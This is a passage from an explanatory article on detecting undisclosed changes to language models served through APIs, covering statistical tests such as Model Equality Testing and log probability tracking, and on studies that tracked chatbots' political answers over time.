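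A smaller test could track the website and the matching snapshot side by side. If only the website's answers changed, the likely cause would be its instructions, settings or choice of model. Nobody seems to have done this with political questions in 2023.

### Detecting a silent change from outside

Chen and colleagues knew which two snapshots they were comparing. A change is harder to notice when the company hasn't announced it or doesn't know about it. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues recount in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) that infrastructure faults at Anthropic in 2025 degraded Claude's replies for weeks before anyone detected them, affecting 16% of requests to one model at the peak. Several groups have developed statistical tests for such changes.

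*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares two batches of replies to the same prompts, for example one from last month and one from today. The method lines up each pair of replies and counts the positions where the text matches. Suppose that, on average, old replies match each other at 20 of 50 positions, new replies match each other at 22, and an old reply matches a new one at 15. The distance between the batches is then 20 + 22 − (2 × 15) = 12. If the model hadn't changed, old and new replies would match about as well as replies within a batch, so the distance would be close to zero.

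They can use a permutation test to check whether a distance of 12 is larger than chance would produce. They mix the two batches, split them at random many times and recalculate the distance each time. If hardly any random split gives a distance of at least 12, the model has probably changed.

Gao and colleagues tested the method on open models they had deliberately altered, for instance by storing the model's numbers less precisely, which saves money. With about ten replies to each of 25 prompts, it detected the typical alteration 77.4% of the time. They then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, at less than a dollar per test, and 11 gave replies that differed from those of Meta's published models. OpenAI has never published GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so the only possible reference for those models is a batch of replies that someone saved earlier.

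In their fine-tuning experiments, the test could detect a single pass of training on 1,000 examples of computer code more than half the time, using prompts that asked the model to continue Wikipedia passages. Training for one purpose therefore had an unintended effect on replies about something else. This also means that detecting a change with such a test doesn't show that a model's political answers have changed.

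Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) present a much cheaper method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. Some APIs return the chosen token along with the probabilities of the most likely alternatives. The researchers send the letter "x", ask for one token and record those probabilities. The values vary slightly between identical requests, so the researchers average them over many requests and use a permutation test to compare the averages from two periods.

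They compared their method with two others on small open models that they had changed very slightly. The accuracy score in the table is the chance that a method rates a changed model as more different than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | What it compares | Accuracy score | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra exam | Scores on 100 multiple-choice questions | 0.878 | $332 |
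| Model Equality Testing | 50-token replies to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |
| Log probability tracking | Probabilities for one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |

Log probability tracking won a comparison designed by its own inventors. Many of the changes tested were tiny, such as one step of fine-tuning, so Model Equality Testing would probably do better on an ordinary update. Still, the methods differ so much in cost that only log probability tracking makes constant monitoring cheap.

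Chauvin and colleagues used it to check 189 services every hour for more than four months in 2025 and found 37 suspected changes. They couldn't confirm any of them, because two of the four providers they asked didn't reply and the other two said they could not share details. None of the 37 was on OpenAI's own API, where the researchers watched 19 models for a combined 6.9 years. At the average rate across all the services, they would have found about six changes there. This is decent evidence that OpenAI kept its snapshots stable in 2025, as it had promised in 2023. However, the researchers set a high threshold, so they may have missed small changes, and the evidence doesn't cover the ChatGPT website.

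The method works only where an API returns probabilities, which 23% of the services on one large marketplace did. The 2026 paper by Chauvin and colleagues avoids this requirement by using prompts for which two next words are almost equally likely. The model can answer such a prompt with either word even at a temperature of zero, but a tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and one of the words stops appearing. The researchers find these prompts by sending random texts three times each and keeping those that get more than one answer. Later they send the prompts again to see whether both words still appear. They tried their method on 131 services and estimated that it costs about a thirtieth as much as comparable methods.

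None of these tests can distinguish a retrained model from new server software. Finding no difference also doesn't prove that the model is unchanged. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied Model Equality Testing to unofficial resellers of OpenAI's and other companies' models, warns that the test covers only the replies sampled and can't certify that a seller is offering the real model. To track political drift, researchers could sensibly run a cheap test every hour and, when it detects a change, run the full set of political questions, which costs far more.

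### Studies that kept measuring

Four recent studies repeated their political questions over time or across versions, and each made a different compromise.

| Study | Models | Schedule | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cen and colleagues | 12, from four companies | Almost daily, 23 July to 12 November 2024 | 12,638 questions |
| *Changing Tunes* | Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic | Weekly for 36 weeks | 200 questions on 12 topics |
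| Aksoy and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 | One comparison across versions | 4,000 answers |
| *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* | Five chatbot set-ups | Twice a day, 13 September to 12 October 2026 | 16,500 judgments |

Aksoy and colleagues offer their method as a reusable framework and have published their code, prompts and outputs. They identify each model by its dated name, give it political statements using several prompts, and test how far each model leans and how far the models differ. They also suggest checking whether results on one questionnaire correlate with results on another, and how much the answers shift when the model has to play a role. Using dated names makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't cover the ChatGPT website and works only until OpenAI retires the model snapshot.

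Cen and colleagues, by contrast, used a model's generic name where the company offered one, so that they would catch updates as they happened. But answers about an election can also change as the campaign develops, so they included 158 questions whose answers shouldn't depend on the news, such as how a candidate voted before 2024, and 32 unrelated questions on subjects such as mathematics and medicine. If a model without internet access describes an old voting record differently in October than in August, campaign news can't be the direct reason. If its mathematics answers change on the same day, the update was probably general.

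They found both gradual drift and sudden shifts. Some coincided with announced updates, and others had no known explanation. Most of the examples they examined were mild but persisted across questions. For this analysis they measured how much the meaning of the replies had changed, which doesn't show whether the replies had moved left or right. The project cost them $33,482, on top of $11,300 in free credits from OpenAI and Google, so few groups could afford to keep it going.

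*Changing Tunes* asked far fewer questions and asked them weekly, which is enough to see a slow trend. The small rightward drift it found was stronger on some topics and in some models than in others, so an average over all 200 questions hides part of it. A weekly schedule can easily miss a brief change. In the autumn 2026 study, Claude Opus 5's unusually neutral answers fell on five days in one week, and a weekly test would have caught at most one of them.

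That study is the only one of the four designed around what ordinary users see. Its author used the chat websites and started a temporary chat each time. The chatbots' judgments were fairly steady, apart from occasional sudden changes. For four of the five set-ups, scores given 25 days apart differed by 0.46 to 0.62 points on average, less than the 0.67 to 0.88 points between different companies' chatbots on the same day. The exception was Mistral's chatbot, because the account moved to a new service. After the move, the average size of its scores fell from 3.20 to 2.50 points, and its stated confidence fell from 4.05 to 2.92 on a five-point scale. Its confidence was lower on every day after the move than on any day before it, so chance is a very poor explanation.

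Claude Sonnet 5's comments were only somewhat longer on the six days when it gave a different knowledge cutoff date, so the author checked whether chance could explain the difference. He calculated the difference in length for all 475,020 ways of choosing 6 days from the 29 usable ones. Fewer than one in 10,000 gave a difference as large as the real one. The test is fair because he had chosen the six days by the cutoff date the model gave, not by the length of its comments.

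He couldn't do this for Opus 5, because he had noticed its five odd days by looking at the scores. Almost any noisy series has a few days that look odd, and testing them against the rest tends to make chance look like a change. So he split the month at an outside event, the release of Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and compared all the days before it with all the days after. This grouped four ordinary days with the five odd ones, which weakened the contrast, but 11 of the 12 measures still differed by more than chance would easily explain.
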